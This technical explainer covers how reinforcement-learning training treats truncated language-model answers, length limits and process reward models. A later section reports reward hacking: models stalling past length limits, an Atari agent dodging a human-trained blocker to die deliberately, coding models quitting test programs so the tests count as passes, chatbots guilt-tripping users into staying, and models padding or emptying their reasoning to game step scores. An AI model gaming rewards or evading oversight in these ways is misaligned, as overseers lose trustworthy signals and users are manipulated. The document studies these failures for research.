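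Now suppose the program updates the model every five minutes and discards unfinished answers. About 97 short answers finish in each period, but no long ones do. If long answers are right 80% of the time and short ones 40%, the model's true success rate is 60%, but the success rate in the training data is 40%. Running the program for longer doesn't help, because every period excludes the long answers.

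With group scoring, a program can't calculate the group's mean until the slowest answer has arrived. If it uses only the early answers, the mean can be wrong. Suppose a question gets four short answers, one of them right, and four long answers, three of them right. The full group has a mean of 0.5, but the short answers, which arrive first, have a mean of 0.25. Using that lower mean raises the advantage of the right short answer from 0.5 to 0.75 and that of each wrong one from −0.5 to −0.25, before division by the standard deviation.

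Nohara and colleagues tested a filter that had a model write 16 answers to each question and train only on the eight shortest. The filter's inventors had reported shorter outputs, but in Nohara and colleagues' runs, two models came to write longer answers than models trained without it. They suggest that the filter also removed the long wrong answers, so the model never learned to avoid them. The filter seemed to work for a while because their program recorded the average length after removing the longest answers.

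That filter selected answers by length, but a program that discards slow answers removes many of the same ones, so it could have the same unintended effect.

### Keeping slow answers in training

DeepSeek (2026), in its report on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, describes a system that still trains on long answers, but later than on short ones. Once enough answers have finished, the system pauses the rest, updates the model and lets the updated model continue each paused answer from the token where it stopped.

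The system is also designed to keep the number of answers in progress steady. DeepSeek first sent out a new batch of questions after each update, which made the training measurements swing severely. It then tried starting a new question whenever all the answers to an earlier one had finished, but a single slow answer could delay the next question. The final version starts a new question once enough answers have finished to make up a group, whichever questions they belong to.

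Short answers still dominate the first batches, and DeepSeek uses two measures to counter this. One is to discard some of the short answers that arrive early. In the example with 100 places, discarding the 100 short answers from the first nine minutes would leave about equal numbers of short and long answers over the next ten minutes. If the program kept discarding short answers after that, it would create a bias toward long answers.

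The other measure limits how many answers from each dataset can be in progress at once. Suppose arithmetic answers take one minute and proofs take ten. If each dataset always has 50 answers in progress, arithmetic answers arrive ten times as often, and this imbalance doesn't fade. Limiting arithmetic to 9 and proofs to 91 would bring in about nine answers of each kind per minute. The limit changes the mixture of lengths only by changing the mixture of datasets, so it doesn't correct any imbalance between short and long answers within the same dataset.

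DeepSeek reports no measured effect for either remedy, so it is unclear how much the early surplus of short answers harmed training or how much the remedies helped.

Keeping slow answers also creates a problem, because an earlier version of the model wrote part of each one. DeepSeek limits how much of this older text enters training and masks tokens that are too out of date. The oldest tokens are likely to be at the start of the slowest answers, so masking probably reduces the weight of long answers more than that of short ones. Engineers could check this by comparing the share of masked tokens in short and long answers.

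## How should a language model be trained on attempts that ran out of room?

DeepSeek's system lets a slow answer continue after an update, but every training program stops an answer that reaches the maximum length. Whether the model was one line from the solution or making no progress, the checking program has no final answer to check. Engineers can score the attempt as wrong or mask it, which means leaving it out of the update.

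Suppose a model attempts a hard question 100 times with a limit of 8,000 tokens. It finishes 60 attempts and gets 42 right. With more room, it would also have got 20 of the other 40 right. Scoring all 40 as wrong discourages 20 sound lines of reasoning along with the 20 bad ones. Masking the unfinished attempts avoids this, but they then go unpenalized while wrong answers are still penalized, so a model that is likely to be wrong does better to keep writing until it runs out of room.

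### Finishing and being right

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, split the training score into two factors. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong or truncated one earns 0. Let p be the probability that the model finishes within the limit, and c the share of its finished answers that are right. Since only a finished answer can be right,

average reward = p × c + (1 − p) × 0 = p × c

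In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The formula holds for each question separately, and the overall score is the average of these products.

The model can raise its score by finishing more often (raising p) or by being right more often when it finishes (raising c), and the two can conflict. Shorter reasoning might raise p to 0.9 but lower c to 0.6, for a score of 0.54, while longer reasoning might lower p to 0.4 and raise c to 0.8, for a score of 0.32.

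In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a model that had already learned to write long solutions, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The limit initially cut off about 40% of its answers, and training first made the answers shorter. Over the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose because the model finished far more often, even though accuracy among finished answers dropped sharply. Accuracy among finished answers began to recover only after that.

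A drop in accuracy among finished answers need not mean that the model reasoned worse. The answers that newly fit within the limit may have come from harder attempts. If 60 of 100 attempts finish and 42 of them are right, accuracy among finished answers is 70%. If 30 more finish and 12 of those are right, accuracy falls to 54/90, or 60%, even though none of the first 60 answers has changed.

### What masking removes from the update

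Group scoring offers two ways to mask a truncated answer, because each answer affects both the group's mean and the update. Engineers can leave it out of the update but still count it as 0 in the mean, which we can call partial masking. With full masking, they leave it out of both. If a group of eight contains three right answers, two wrong ones and three truncated ones, the advantages are:

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Truncated |
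|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score as wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Partial masking | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Full masking | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

Under full masking, a wrong answer is much worse for the model than an unfinished one.

The effect on training follows from the product p × c. A small change to the model can raise the product through either factor, so the gradient has two parts:

∇(p × c) = p∇c + c∇p

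Here ∇c is the direction that makes finished answers more accurate, and ∇p is the direction that makes the model finish more often. If we set aside clipping and the divisions by length and standard deviation, the three rules follow these directions on average:

score as wrong: p∇c + c∇p

partial masking: p∇c + (1 − p)c∇p

full masking: p∇c

Full masking completely removes the push toward finishing. Partial masking keeps some of it, because the truncated answers lower the group's mean from c to p × c, which adds (1 − p)c to the advantage of every finished answer, right or wrong. The fraction of the push that remains equals the fraction of answers the limit cuts off, whether that is 40% or 5%.

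He et al. compared the three rules on a 7-billion-parameter model, using an 8K limit and 16 answers per question. Under full masking, accuracy among finished answers kept rising, but overall accuracy fell and the limit cut off a steadily growing share of answers. They write that this appears to be "a form of reward hacking", meaning that the model does well on the training signal in a way its designers did not intend. Under the other two rules, overall accuracy rose, while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply early in training. Results for partial masking generally fell between those of the other two rules, as expected from the formulas.

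If the model in our example let its 18 wrong answers run past the limit, accuracy among finished answers would rise from 70% to 100% without any more right answers, so it has an incentive to stall when it is likely to be wrong. But the growth in truncation does not establish that the model had learned to do this. It could also have learned that longer reasoning is more accurate, and written some useful answers that were too long to fit within the limit.

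A test with more room gives some evidence against that explanation. When He and colleagues let the trained models write up to 32K tokens on AIME 2024, the fully masked model was no more accurate than the others, though it should have been more accurate if it had learned to reason better at length. They suggest it may have learned less because fewer and fewer answers contributed to each update.

All three rules gave the same accuracy at 32K, so He and colleagues chose to score truncated answers as wrong, which produced much shorter answers. In their main run, the 8K stage cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy at 32K stayed about the same. When they raised the limit in later stages, answers grew longer again and accuracy improved. Penalizing some sound reasoning early in training therefore did this model little lasting harm.

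### Experiments that favour masking

DAPO includes masking under the name "overlong filtering". According to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DAPO's developers found that penalising truncated answers under a 16K limit could confuse the model, since some of those answers were well reasoned. Masking them made training more stable and improved the results.

DAPO can also use a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit. With a hard limit of 8,000 tokens, a right answer of 7,900 tokens earns 1, and the same answer with 200 more tokens earns 0. If a penalty instead starts at 6,000 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at 8,000, a right answer earns 1 at 6,000 tokens, 0.5 at 7,000 and 0 at the limit. The model can then earn more by shortening a long answer even before it reaches the limit.

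Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage they compared masking with a negative reward, starting both runs from the same model. Masking clearly helped at 8K, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of answers. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained with masking did worse. The table gives scores after the 32K stage, in tests that let the models write up to 32K or 64K tokens. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems.

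| Test | Masked, 32K | Penalised, 32K | Masked, 64K | Penalised, 64K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The differences in mathematics scores are small. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7, so a gap of 1.2 between two models could easily be chance. Still, the penalised model scored higher in all eight comparisons, and by about 3 points on the newer programming problems.

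They attribute its lead to its shorter answers, more of which fit into 32K tokens. The mathematics scores support this, since the gaps at least halve when the token limit doubles for both models. The gap on the newer programming problems does not shrink, so brevity cannot be the only reason.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Part I*, a comparison of common training techniques. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B with limits of 8K, 16K and 20K tokens. Masking helped substantially at 8K but far less at 20K.

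They also examined the answers that the limit cut off. The 20K limit more often stopped answers that were repeating themselves or had no prospect of ending, while the 8K limit stopped more answers that were long but still coherent. This would explain why masking helps most under a short limit, where a penalty more often punishes sound reasoning. Under a long limit, the penalty mostly discourages rambling, so masking removes a useful deterrent.

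One result from Liu, Liu and colleagues seems to conflict with the growth in truncation that He and colleagues saw. When the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B was trained without masking, endless repetition made up a growing share of the truncated answers. With masking, that share stayed low. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that masking helps the model learn when an answer is complete.

But the share of truncated answers that are repetitive can fall even if the model writes just as many repetitive answers. Suppose 10 out of 20 truncated answers are repetitive. If masking lets 30 more sensible answers run over the limit, the share falls from one half to one fifth, although the model still writes 10 repetitive answers. Engineers would need to count both kinds to know whether masking had reduced the repetition.

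The results at 8K are still hard to reconcile. He and colleagues found no gain from masking once the model had room to finish, while Liu, Yang and colleagues found a clear gain in a test that also allowed 32K tokens. The two groups started from different models and trained on different questions. Both averaged the update over all tokens, which gives long answers more total weight than GRPO's division does and so makes a truncation penalty especially heavy. Masking might help less in a comparison that used GRPO's division.

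### What a short limit costs on hard problems

Average scores can hide the harm that a short limit does, because the limit mostly affects hard questions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three limits, scoring truncated answers as wrong. They tested it on AIME 2024 and on MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems:

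| Limit in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 83.9% | 28.9% | 15,956 |
| 8,192 tokens | 81.8% | 24.8% | 4,465 |
| 6,144 tokens | 80.9% | 20.2% | 2,821 |
| 4,096 tokens | 77.7% | 19.2% | 2,481 |

With the shortest limit, the model lost a third of its accuracy on AIME but only 7% of its accuracy on MATH500. More than 75% of responses to the AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for MATH500. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4-point loss at 8,192 tokens amounts to little more than one problem, and the larger losses at shorter limits are stronger evidence.

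If a question is so hard that every right answer is longer than the limit, none of the three scoring rules can help, because every answer in a group with no right answers gets an advantage of 0. The model can learn from such a question only if engineers raise the limit or give credit for partial progress.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore set the maximum length separately from the length they want. They let the model write up to 16,384 tokens, so the limit rarely cuts off an answer, and add a bonus of 0.5 to the reward for a right answer that stays under a target such as 4,096 tokens. The total reward is 1.5 for a short right answer, 1 for a long right answer and −0.5 for a wrong answer, so training encourages brevity but still favors a long right answer over a wrong one.

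In a further version, they set different targets for easy, medium and hard questions, judging difficulty by how many of the model's attempts succeed. The program revises the targets as the model improves. With this method and a variant of it, accuracy on AIME rose by 6.1 points while answers became 63% shorter. Shorter answers therefore need not bring the losses shown in the table. However, generating answers of up to 16,384 tokens takes more computing time, which is often why engineers set a short limit.

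A short limit can also be useful as a temporary stage. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that training at 8K lowered their model's score on AIME 2025 from 48.4 to 44.6, but after a further stage at 16K it scored 56.7, compared with 51.8 for a model that skipped the 8K stage. They suspect the short limit taught the model to reason more compactly, which left it more room for hard problems later.

He et al. compared a training run that started with an 8K-token limit and moved to 16K with one that used 16K throughout. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, but the run that started at 8K took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps. A model released right after the 8K stage would not have the later training at 16K to make up for lost accuracy.

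### Agents that run out of turns

A language model working as an agent alternates between writing and using tools, for example by editing a file, running a test and reading the result. Engineers limit its turns and time as well as its tokens. When an agent runs out of any of these, it may leave unfinished work that a program can test, which a mathematics answer rarely does.

DeepSWE, an open coding agent from 2025, used a version of masking. Its developers gave zero reward to attempts that hit a limit and excluded them from the update, and found that this made training more stable. When other engineers tried this on a coding agent that had already learned from many long recorded attempts, its reward fell continuously until training collapsed. These engineers think the results differed because DeepSWE started without such preparation and trained on simpler tasks.

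Training had also collapsed when the engineers scored truncated attempts as failures. Early in training, about 20% of this second agent's attempts ran out of turns or tokens, often because it kept writing new tests and changing the code without submitting it. The engineers checked the code from those attempts and found that about 24% had already fixed the bug. Giving them a reward of zero penalized working repairs, and masking them gave the agent little reason to submit its fixes.

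The engineers had the program submit the code automatically when an attempt ran out of room. A working repair earns 1 if the agent submits it and 0.5 if the program does, so the agent gains by submitting but still gets some credit for work it failed to hand in. Since 24% of truncated attempts succeed, running out of room earns about 0.12 on average. After each turn, the program reports how many steps remain, which makes the agent time-aware in Pardo and colleagues' sense.

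With automatic submission and partial credit, the reward rose steadily and the agent used longer attempts. This comparison does not isolate the effect of masking, because the successful run also had information about unfinished work that the masked run lacked. But it suggests that engineers should test an agent's unfinished work before deciding how to treat the attempt.

Partial masking is another option for agents. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching the web in at most eight turns. About 10 to 15% of attempts ended without a valid answer because they ran out of turns or tokens. They gave these attempts a reward of −0.2 and counted them in the group's mean, but masked them from the update. The earlier formula also holds for negative rewards, so partial masking keeps only about 10 to 15% of the push toward finishing that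 the agent would get without masking.

The program treats a malformed tool call more strictly than running out of turns. At first, it returned an error message and let the agent continue. A smaller model trained this way began to produce large numbers of malformed calls after about 40 steps, which crashed the training. The program now ends the attempt at the first malformed call, gives the attempt a reward of −0.2 and keeps it in the update. The agent therefore learns directly from malformed calls but only indirectly from using up its turns.

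### Spent budgets and broken machines

An attempt can also end without a result because a server failed. In a log that records only success or failure, this looks the same as running out of budget, but the two affect an average differently.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts. Server faults stop 100 of them at random, 300 run out of budget, and 600 finish, 420 of them successfully. If we discard the attempts stopped by server faults and count those that ran out of budget as failures, the success rate is 420/900, or 47%. This is the right figure for an agent that will have the same budget when it is used. Counting the attempts stopped by server faults as failures too gives 42%, and discarding both groups gives 70%.

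The server faults here cut attempts off completely at random. Running out of budget is usually an informative cut-off, because group scoring compares only final results and doesn't account for signs that an attempt was going badly.

Mixing up the two causes can also lead engineers to choose the wrong training tasks. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a single agent on several kinds of work, including code repair and office tasks. They screen many of the new tasks by having a model attempt each one eight times, with limits of 100 or 150 steps and 90 minutes. They count a task as unsolved if no attempt succeeds, and as invalid if execution errors prevent it from completing the screening.

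Of the first 4,886 code-repair tasks, 3,157 were unsolved and 114 were invalid. Zhang and colleagues removed the invalid tasks and kept the unsolved ones, reserving 20% of their sampling for tasks the agent has not yet solved. An invalid task left in that group would use up attempts without producing a success. Labelling the unsolved tasks invalid would do more damage because it would remove nearly two thirds of the tasks, including those that could teach the agent something new.

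The distinction also matters when software agents run the training. In *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe iCoder-27B, a model for designing chips and speeding up programs on graphics processors. People wrote the ground rules, and an AI agent chose and ran the experiments. The rules allow three verdicts on a piece of code: pass, fail and unjudged. With only pass and fail, a fault in the checking program could get sound code penalized. The agent did encounter false verdicts and outputs that degenerated as they grew longer. In response to such problems, it changed which attempts could earn a reward and how much room each attempt had.

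In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) present software that turns scientific programs into tasks for agents, such as repairing a simulation of ocean currents. Its records distinguish wrong scientific results, incomplete work and infrastructure failures. On 85 hard tasks with a one-hour time limit, agents ran out of time in 37.3% of attempts, with each task weighted equally. Geng and colleagues count these attempts as unsuccessful.

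That is the right score for a test of what an agent can deliver in an hour, because the hour is part of the task. It could be wrong for training an agent that will have a whole day, since some unfinished attempts may have succeeded with more time.

### Choosing a rule

The right treatment depends on how often the truncated attempts would have succeeded with more room. Call this share m. Without the limit, the success rate on a question would be

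p × c + (1 − p) × m

In the opening example, half of the truncated answers would have been right, so the rate is 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. Scoring every truncated answer as wrong gives 0.42, which is correct only if m is 0. Full masking gives 0.7, which is correct only if truncated answers would have been right as often as finished ones.

Engineers can estimate m by letting a random sample of truncated attempts continue under a much higher limit, just as they might let some of the supervisor's stopped robots run on. They can then give every truncated attempt at that question a reward of m. With m held fixed, training follows

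p∇c + (c − m)∇p

The push toward finishing is now proportional to c − m. In the example it is 0.2, compared with 0.7 when truncated answers count as wrong and 0 under full masking. If the truncated attempts would have done better than the finished ones, the push becomes negative and training favours longer answers.

The value of m depends on the length limit. It may be high under a short limit, which cuts off many sound answers, and is probably low under a long one, where more of the answers cut off are endless repetition. This fits the finding that masking helps at 8K but not at 32K. The value of m can also change during training. As a model learns to be brief, the answers that still run out of room may increasingly be ones that would have failed anyway, so an early estimate of m could later be too high.

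If users will face the same limit, an unfinished answer is useless to them, so training should score it as wrong even if the model would have gone on to answer correctly. Engineers who want to save computing time without forbidding long answers can subtract a small amount from the reward for each token. A right answer that takes 20,000 tokens then still earns more than a wrong one of the same length, and rambling lowers the reward even when the answer finishes within the limit.

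A single value of m for each question does not distinguish a nearly finished proof from an answer that keeps repeating the same line. For coding agents, engineers can often do better by running the tests on the code as the agent left it, which gives each truncated attempt its own score.

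## What have agents done to end or prolong episodes?

When He and colleagues used full masking, more and more of their model's answers ran past the length limit, but they could not establish that the model had learned to stall. Other researchers have recorded cases where it is clearer what a system did and why it earned a higher score. Some of these systems were reinforcement learners, but others searched for good moves or picked the best of several replies, so this behaviour doesn't require reinforcement learning.

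### Dying to replay an easy level

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes reinforcement learners that deliberately die on Level 1 of the Atari game Road Runner. The player controls a bird that earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking out the coyote that chases it. When the bird dies, the agent loses a life but the game continues. If the death comes at the right moment, the agent repeats part of Level 1. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so the agent earns more by repeating Level 1 than by moving on.

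Suppose an agent can earn 1,000 points by dying and replaying a stretch of Level 1, or 200 points by using the same life on Level 2. Dying then leaves it 800 points better off. An expert who could earn 3,000 points on Level 2 would lose 2,000 by dying. But to become an expert, the agent would have to practise on Level 2, where it earns less at first.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether human oversight could prevent such deaths. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the game, blocked any action that was about to lose a life on Level 1, and penalized the agent for trying it. A neural network trained on the person's decisions then took over.

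Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they were almost as common as without any oversight. The agent had found a new way to die, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The bird looked different in that position, which presumably caused the network to err, so the agent escaped both the block and the penalty.

The death rate also jumped a few times earlier in the run, but the agent's reward fell each time, so those deaths were ordinary failures. Once the agent had found the corner, deaths and reward rose together. This is good evidence that dying increased the agent's reward, but it doesn't show that the agent understood the network. Saunders and colleagues describe the process as a random search for images that the network gets wrong. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training labels and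 retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported a related shortcut by language models they were training with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The models wrote code that quit the test program before the tests had run, in a way that the grading program counted as a pass, so they earned the reward for working code without writing any. The test ended early, but the model's episode still ran to its normal end.

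Agents also stop early when they gain nothing by it, so an early ending alone does not show that an agent is exploiting its reward. In one task from *Singularity-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 had 12 hours to build a program that serves a large language model to users, and was told to use all of them. At four reduced levels of reasoning effort, it stopped after 3.8 to 10.9 hours, and its program earned more simulated income the longer it had worked. On another task, agents declared the work done too soon, misread the clock or ended the session while their own training jobs were still running.

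### Circling, pausing and chatting

The best-known case of an agent prolonging an episode comes from a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learner whose reward was its score in CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

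DeepMind (2020) treats the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. With potential-based bonuses, the agent would have gained nothing by circling, but the designers would still have had to reward it for finishing.

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games without any reinforcement learning. It used a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up, then searched for button presses that would raise them further. It played Tetris badly, and when the blocks were about to reach the top and every other move led to a loss, it paused the game and left it paused. The program didn't limit how long a game could last, so a pause could put off the loss forever.

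Chatbots can also prolong an episode, if we count a conversation as one. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues described an experiment on a chat app with millions of users. A language model wrote several replies to each message, and a second model picked the one most likely to keep the user engaged. This raised the average length of conversations by up to 70%. The language model did not change, so this was not reinforcement learning.

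A longer conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it, or that the chatbot makes it hard to leave. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how six popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making her feel guilty. One of the apps never did this. The researchers observed finished products, so their results don't show whether training for engagement caused the behaviour.

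### Paying for each reasoning step

When a language model attempts a mathematics problem, a single reward at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Engineers can train a second model, called a process reward model, to score every step. The total reward then depends partly on the number of steps, which the first model controls.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied what happens when a learner adds up these scores. They trained a process reward model on people's judgements of individual steps and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One of their examples is a failed attempt to rotate a complex number. In the first three steps the model plans, and in the other six it calculates:

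| Step | Content | Score | Sum from here on | Return based on the minimum |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Calculation | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Calculation | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Calculation | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Calculation | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | Calculation | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
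| 9 | Calculation | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The ordinary return, in the fourth column, is positive for every planning step and negative for every calculation, including the two that scored well. Training on this return makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. If the model had stopped after step 3, its total would have been 2.71, more than the 2.54 it earned by trying to solve the problem.

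A model that calculated without mistakes would earn a reward of about 8 for nine good steps, more than it would earn by stopping at the plan. While the model still makes mistakes, it earns more by leaving out the calculation, much as a clumsy robot with a large survival bonus earns more by standing still. Even a model that made no mistakes would earn more by padding its solution, since every extra planning step adds almost 1.

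The model learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. In one example, it answered a trigonometry problem with seven steps that named useful identities but never calculated a value. Training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

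### Counting only the worst step

PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, replaces the sum with the minimum. If w is the step with the lowest score, the return from step t is

return = score of step w, if t comes before w or is w

return = 0, if t comes after w

In the example, the seventh step is the worst, at −0.70. That step and all earlier ones get a return of −0.70, and the last two get 0. The planning steps are no longer rewarded in their own right, because they led to a mistake.

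In practice, PURE uses a smoother version that needs no change to the rest of the training program. It multiplies each score r by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, and then adds up the results as usual:

weight of a step = exp(−r/T), divided by the sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps

The setting T controls how close this comes to the minimum. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the seventh step gets 82% of the weight and the whole attempt earns −0.66.

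Training was far more stable with this return. The model needed only about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of one trained only on correct final answers, and its best saved version did about as well on the five tests. But after 270 updates, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The same thing happened in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

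Cheng and colleagues blame the process reward model, which reads from left to right. When it scores "Thank you.", it has no information that no solution will follow, and it detects no mistake in the text so far.

The minimum itself also favours short answers, because an extra step can never raise it:

min(r₁, …, rₙ, rₙ₊₁) ≤ min(r₁, …, rₙ)

Summing mostly positive scores rewards the model for adding steps. If the return is the minimum score instead, each new step can only lower it or leave it unchanged. In the rotation example, stopping after the plan would have given the model a minimum of 0.75 instead of −0.70. Using the minimum removes the reward for padding, but the model can still avoid mistakes by not attempting the problem.

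The reward also has to depend on the result to discourage empty answers. Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for 800 of their 8,000 problems, and training with the minimum then remained stable. This model had the highest average on the five tests, 53.3%, but nearly all of its lead came from one set of 40 problems. It solved 33 of them, while the model trained only on step scores solved 24. The results are therefore stronger evidence that known answers prevent the collapse than that adding them improves reasoning.

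### When the baseline changes the number of steps

A different exploit appeared when Cheng and colleagues changed the baseline. Their usual method spreads the baseline over a fixed number of tokens. In the alternative, they subtracted the average score per step from every step. If a solution has n steps and the average is b, this gives

total = sum of weighted scores − n × b

Suppose b is 0.1 and is subtracted at each step. If the weighted scores add up to 0.6, a five-step solution is left with 0.1 and a one-step solution with 0.5. De Asis and colleagues corrected the same distortion in tasks of varying length.

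The training program started a new step wherever the model left a blank line. The model learned to leave none, so the program counted its whole solution as one step with an excessive number of tokens, even though the model wrote no less. The process reward model then gave the entire solution only one score, so engineers lost the detailed feedback they had wanted.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw solutions shrink to a single step under another formula. It gives each correct step in a K-step solution 1/K and each wrong one −1/K, then subtracts the average step reward from each step. *ScalePRM* attributes the shrinking to the division, since one correct step earns 1 and each of ten correct steps earns only 0.1. But those ten steps still add up to 1, and it is the subtraction that makes the long solution worse overall. With an average of 0.1, the ten-step solution totals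 0 and the single step gets 0.9.

### From 19 steps to 39

ScalePRM trains process reward models without human labels or known answers. A language model checks each solution 16 times, and a majority vote determines whether each step is correct. The resulting reward model generates reasoning before it evaluates each step, then evaluates the whole solution at the end.

Rahman and colleagues used this reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward formulas. One of them was

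reward = 0.4 × share of steps judged correct + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. As training went on, the number of steps rose steadily. After 80 updates, the model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. After 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer. The longer solution spent its first ten steps restating the question and converting two numbers, which had taken three steps before.

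Adding easy steps to a solution raises the share of its steps that are correct. If the reward model marks one step wrong in both a 19-step and a 39-step version, the rewards are 0.6 + 0.4 × 18/19 = 0.979 and 0.6 + 0.4 × 38/39 = 0.990. Group scoring magnifies this difference of 0.011. Suppose a group is half 19-step versions and half 39-step versions, and the reward model judges every solution correct. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the long ones an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, which is the same gap as between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group.

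Another formula, Selective Advantage, was meant to give credit more precisely. It reinforces only the steps judged correct in a successful solution and discourages only the steps judged wrong in a failed one. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions lengthened even more sharply. The reward model had trouble checking long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong, so the model being trained could avoid most of the penalty for a failed solution by writing at length.

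When Rahman and colleagues based the reward only on a verdict on the whole answer and did not restrict the answer's format, the model also learned to add a second, unrelated problem and solve that one. In one example, it answered 2.5 to a question about a walk, when the right answer was 204, and then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The reward model gave the response full marks. Accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero while the training reward reached its maximum.

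Requiring a single answer with nothing after it removed this exploit. With that rule in place and the reward model's verdict as its only reward, the model averaged 47.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on known answers. Step-by-step checking helped the reward model reach a verdict, but the reward did not depend on the number of steps.

### Agents that kept gathering evidence

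Agents that use tools can prolong an episode by looking for more information. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent could inspect footage, check sound and edit clips over many turns before it handed in a result. Two graders scored its work, one judging the final result and the other each turn. The advantage of a turn was

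advantage = result advantage + 0.5 × turn advantage

One version used this formula throughout training. In another, the researchers reduced the weight from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30, so only the result counted for the remaining 20 updates. In Fine Cut, the longest of the four kinds of editing task, the agent adds sound and transitions.

| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Stopped by a limit | Score, all tasks | Score, Fine Cut |
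|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| Result only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Turn rewards throughout | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 | 0.239 |
| Turn rewards phased out | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 | 0.293 |

When given turn rewards throughout, the agent kept calling tools to collect evidence and often used up its budget before submitting anything. After update 30, its turn rewards continued to rise while its results got worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that inspecting and checking helped the agent at first, but that it later did so much of both that it ran out of budget.

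Unlike the boat, the agent was not collecting a larger total reward by staying longer. The formula compares each turn only with the same turn in other attempts at the task, and doesn't add later rewards to earlier turns. But if the grader scores inspecting another clip at turn 40 higher than handing in the result, training makes the agent less likely to hand in the result at that turn. If this happens at every turn, the episode gets longer even though no reward depends on its length.

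The result score also loses its influence when no attempt in a group delivers anything, since only the turn rewards then affect the update.

Phasing out the turn rewards cut the share of attempts stopped by a limit from 44.1% to 6.2%. The two versions had the same training for the first 20 updates, so this is good evidence that continued turn rewards caused much of the problem. But the figures come from one model and one kind of work, with each final version tested four times on 81 tasks.

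Some of the extra work was useful. The agent with phased-out rewards still took about 12 more turns than the one trained only on results, and it scored higher overall. On Fine Cut, even the agent that often ran out of room did better than the one trained only on results. A penalty on every additional turn could therefore have removed useful inspection as well as wasted turns.

### When longer work may be better work

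In one *Singularity-Bench* task, AI agents had to build a training system and use it to improve a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, at solving command-line problems. Tests at the end of each attempt determined the reward, regardless of how many turns the attempt took. When Claude Opus 5 ran the training, the smaller model's average attempt on problems held out from training grew from 19.4 to 29.6 turns. When Opus 5.5 ran it, the share of attempts longer than 60 turns rose from 2.7% to 12.6%.

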